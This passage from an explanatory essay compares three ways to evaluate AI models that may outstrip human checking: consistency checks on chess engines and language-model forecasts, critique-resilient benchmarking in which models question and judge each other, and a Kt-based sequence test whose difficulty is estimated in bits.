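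The researchers generated 200,000 positions without pawns, then rotated and reflected them. For about 180 positions, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, playing Leela's recommended move changed its rating by that much about 120 times. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to deliver checkmate.

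Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to produce contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. As with KataGo, deliberately looking for weaknesses revealed more of them than ordinary play did.

Fluri and colleagues asked two language models 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

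| Rule | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100 per cent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the two ways to calculate the chance that two events both happen must give the same answer. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance that a train will be late if it rains. The chance of both is then 30 per cent. If the model also gives a 40 per cent chance that the train will be late overall, and a 50 per cent chance of rain given that the train is late, the chance of both is 20 per cent, so its estimates are inconsistent.

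GPT-4 looks much worse on Bayes' rule than on the other rules, partly because of the scoring. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two results, so a gap of just over 4 points counts as strong, while for negation the gap has to exceed 20 points. Comparing the two models is fairer because the same scoring applies to both, and GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

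When the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, strong contradictions between events and their negations fell to 2.9 per cent, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. A developer who trained a model to pass a published list of checks might therefore learn little about its consistency elsewhere.

The legal experiments involved decisions that judges disagree on. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. One can see that this is a mistake without knowing who deserved bail. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording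 a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

A model can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. A model that always answers 50 per cent gives an event and its negation a total of 100 per cent and never changes its answer when someone rewords the question. It also satisfies Bayes' rule, because both ways of calculating the chance that two events both happen give 25 per cent. Asking about three candidates for one job could catch this model, since they can't each have a 50 per cent chance of getting it, but a model that gave each of them a third would pass. Adding more rules makes such simple strategies harder, but no number of them can expose false beliefs that are perfectly consistent with each other.

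Failing a check doesn't show that a model is worse than people either. Leela gives contradictory ratings and still beats every human player, and most people in the cannonball experiment broke a basic rule of probability. How far to trust a model depends on how often it gives contradictory answers and how much harm a mistake would do. Fluri and colleagues' claim that simple contradictions make a model's forecasts "inherently untrustworthy" therefore seems too strong as a general rule. A chess player can tolerate 180 bad ratings in 200,000 more easily than a court can 78 bad decisions in 1,560.

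### Models that criticise each other

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, prepare for what they call the "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks no longer measure progress. They say that at least one of four conditions then holds:

- People can't reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
- People can't verify a proposed reference answer.
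- People can't judge an answer as a whole.
- People can't label questions by difficulty, because they can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one.

A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the step before it, and one method relies on this. In this method, a witness is evidence of a specific error, such as a counterexample, a failed code test or two lines that contradict each other.

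One model writes a question and answers it. A second model can first object that the answer is wrong or the question is unclear, and if the objection succeeds, the question is discarded. Otherwise, the second model answers the question, and the first model accepts or criticises that answer. The two models can debate a criticism for up to five turns each. The other models then vote on the criticism, and if they aren't unanimous, a person decides.

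One question was about the eigenvalues of a certain kind of mathematical operator, which form an infinite list of numbers. The answering model had to prove that they approach zero, state when their squares have a finite sum, and explain the significance of that sum. It got the first two parts right. In the third, it took the square root of the sum of the squares and called it the trace norm. The question-setter objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For a list containing only 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7. The question-setter also pointed out that the answer stated as a general fact something that holds only in some settings.

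The answering model conceded both points. Five of the six judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted to reject it, although it wrote in its explanation that the answer had been wrong. That one vote was enough to send the dispute to a person, who could settle it by looking up two definitions without checking the proof. The question was fairly standard, though, so the example is better as an illustration of the procedure than as a test of whether it works beyond human understanding.

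Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same shape as the Elo formula. The probability that model *b* succeeds on question *i* from model *a* is

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b-\alpha_a-\delta_{a,i})}}$$

Here $\beta_b$ is the answering model's strength, $\alpha_a$ is the usual difficulty of the question-setter's questions, and $\delta_{a,i}$ is how much harder or easier this question is than usual. If the strength is 2, the usual difficulty is 1 and the question is typical, the probability of success is 73 per cent. If the question is 1 point harder than usual, the probability falls to 50 per cent. The method estimates all these numbers from wins and losses, so nobody has to judge difficulty in advance.

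Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the others' questions. Of 2,464 pairings, 1,897 produced a result that counted. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale formed the top group, and GPT-3.5 came last. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions. They predicted 92 per cent of results on questions not used to calculate the ratings, compared with 65 per cent for a simple baseline. The method therefore measures something close to what ordinary tests measure, at least where people can still run both.

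An answer that survives criticism may still contain an error that the critic missed, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. Their data suggest that this matters a good deal, because in 1,201 of the 1,226 wins for answering models, the model that set the question accepted the answer and no judge looked at it. If both models had learned the same false theorem, a wrong answer based on it would have counted as a win.

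The method can also penalise an answer for being too advanced. If the judges agree that an answer leaves out steps they need to check it, the answering model loses, even if the answer is right. This stops a model from winning with answers the judges cannot understand, but a model far ahead of its judges would have to explain itself at their level to get credit.

### Whether AI judges only move the problem

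Replacing human judges with models doesn't seem to solve the problem, because someone still has to know whether the models judge correctly. People who can't check an answer may not be able to check a model's verdict on it either.

The reply is that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole answer. Marro and colleagues tested this by replacing the human judges with each model in turn, including GPT-3.5. The rankings of the answering models hardly changed (correlations were at least 0.97). But people had ruled on only 44 disputes about answers, about 2 per cent of the results that counted. If the replacement affected only those disputes, even a very bad judge could hardly have changed the rankings much.

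The cases where the judges agree are more worrying. The models unanimously settled more than nine in ten disputes about answers, and no person had to review those verdicts. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Marro and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges favoured longer answers or those in a particular position. Asking the judges about one specific error should reduce these biases, but it can't reveal a falsehood that all the judges accept.

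An examiner can measure an AI judge's accuracy on disputes that people can settle, and can have people review a random sample of unanimous verdicts. Neither check shows how accurate the judge is on disputes that people can't settle, so the objection is right that AI judges don't remove the need for trust. But they reduce what people must take on trust from a long answer to a series of short claims, which helps as long as people can check some of those claims.

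### Building the difficulty into the question

An examiner who invents a rule and generates a sequence from it knows how the sequence continues, but someone who sees only the sequence has to find the rule. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses this difference to produce questions that have known answers but that the strongest current models often fail. He also estimates how hard each question is before anyone has solved it.

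The estimate uses a quantity called *Kt*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\}$$

Here *p* is any rule that produces the sequence *x*, $\ell(p)$ is the length of its description in bits, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps needed to run it. Suppose the best rule takes 20 bits to describe and 1,024 steps to run. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, *Kt* is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A blind search that ran all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible 20-bit descriptions for 1,024 steps each would take 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. Each extra bit of *Kt* doubles the number of steps.

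In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a test of this kind, the C-test, which used a programming language so simple that even "the days of the week" would need a long program. The new version writes rules in English and uses a small language model to measure them in bits. A phrase that the model gives a probability of one in eight counts as 3 bits, because 8 is 2³, so familiar phrases add fewer bits than strange ones. The steps are the pieces of text, called tokens, that the model processes to work out the continuation. The measure also accounts for what the visible terms already reveal, so a description counts as 0 bits if the small model can continue the sequence without it.

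One of Hernández-Orallo's examples is a sequence that begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" gives Albania next, but infinitely many other rules fit these five. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, except Albania" gives Greece, and another rule repeats the five countries forever.

He calls a continuation unquestionable if every rule that fits the visible terms, and takes nearly as few bits to state as the shortest such rule, continues the sequence in the same way. "Nearly" means within the length of the shortest exception clause, which was about 21 bits for the main small model, Qwen3-14B. A rule that only adds an exception to the best rule therefore doesn't count as a serious alternative. The letters *a, b, b, c, c* fail this requirement because "write the *n*th letter *n* times" gives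 another *c*, while "write *a* once and each later letter twice" gives *d*, and the two rules take about the same number of bits. Showing more terms usually solves the problem, because a rule that lists the terms gets longer with each one.

A Gemini model wrote 151 sequences and proposed the rival rules. After checks that the rules gave repeatable results, 107 sequences remained, and 71 of those were unquestionable when Qwen3-14B measured the costs. The main test used the 51 of these 71 that Qwen3-14B could continue when given a suitable hint or the full rule.

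One of the 51 begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Each term is the name of a month spelled backwards and cut to three letters, followed by the month's number, so June gives *enu6*. The hint "Month names reversed" accounts for 39.5 bits, and the 1,792 tokens Qwen3-14B used add 10.8, for a total of 50.3. Six of the twelve models tested solved this one on all three attempts.

A much harder sequence starts *red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71*. The colours are in order of their value in snooker, but each number takes several steps to work out. Brown is the fourth ball and is worth 4. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, whose square is 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 makes 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. An even result would then be halved. This sequence scored 302.9 bits, and none of the twelve models solved it in 36 attempts, although most continued the colours correctly.

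Success fell as *Kt* rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model's ability was measured as the *Kt*, in bits, at which it would be expected to succeed half the time. For the ten models also in Epoch AI's index of general capability, the two measures had a correlation of 0.87. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and its expected success rate fell below a third at about 190 bits. The hardest question scored 380 bits, but only ten questions scored above 190. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of those ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

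### How far to trust the scale

Each *Kt* score is only an upper limit, because nobody can be sure of having found the lowest-scoring rule. In the months example, the researcher's program had listed two hints that take slightly fewer bits, "Months reversed" and "Months spelled backwards", but never tried them. A few bits hardly matter, but a cleverer shortcut could make a question far easier than its score suggests. One sequence of chemical elements has a complicated full rule and scored 200.7 bits, but each block of eight elements appeared twice, so a model could give the required five terms by spotting the repetition. Claude Sonnet 5 got it right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

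The scale also depends on which small model does the measuring. The months sequence scored 50.3 bits with Qwen3-14B, 113.5 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 127.7 with Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the whole rule. All three put the twelve models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the number of bits. It is unclear how much the theory contributes. Leaving out the running time changed the correlation with success only from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the characters in the lowest-scoring description found for the whole sequence gave a correlation of −0.70.

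The same Gemini model wrote the questions, checked them, took the test and marked the answers. Hernández-Orallo checked its marking by comparing the terms mechanically and found few errors, though the model did mark one wrong answer to the chemical elements question as correct. The right terms are already recorded, so the examiner can easily remove this risk by marking mechanically and, unlike Marro and colleagues, doesn't need an AI judge.

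No people took the test, so it can't show that any model is superhuman. It also covers only sequences, mostly based on English and Western culture. It is doubtful that the hardest items measure intelligence, because a long chain of arbitrary arithmetic takes a long description but has little to do with what most people mean by the word. Hernández-Orallo presents the test as the first of a series and suggests small games as the next step.

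### Choosing between the methods

| | Consistency checks | Critique-resilient benchmarking | New C-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner needs | A rule that connects the right answers to different questions | Critics who can find errors, and judges who can assess one alleged error | A rule that generates the question, and a model that can follow it |
| What a pass shows | The examiner found no contradiction | No critic made an objection that the judges upheld | The model gave the intended answer to a question of estimated difficulty |
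| Where it applies | Any field with logically connected questions, including law and forecasting | Fields where short evidence can expose an error, such as mathematics and programming | Problems that someone can build from a known answer, so far only sequences |

Only the C-test gives direct evidence that an answer is right, and only because the examiner knew the answer beforehand. It can't help with a question that nobody has answered, such as which drug would work best for a particular patient. Consistency checks work on such questions, but they can only find faults. Criticism can help with part of the drug question, since critics can easily point out a dangerous interaction that others can look up, but a subtle misjudgement of the patient's chances is harder to catch this way.

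A model could prescribe consistently, withstand expert criticism, and still be wrong about the drug. But passing both tests might persuade a hospital that a cautious clinical trial was justified, and people could check the trial's results.
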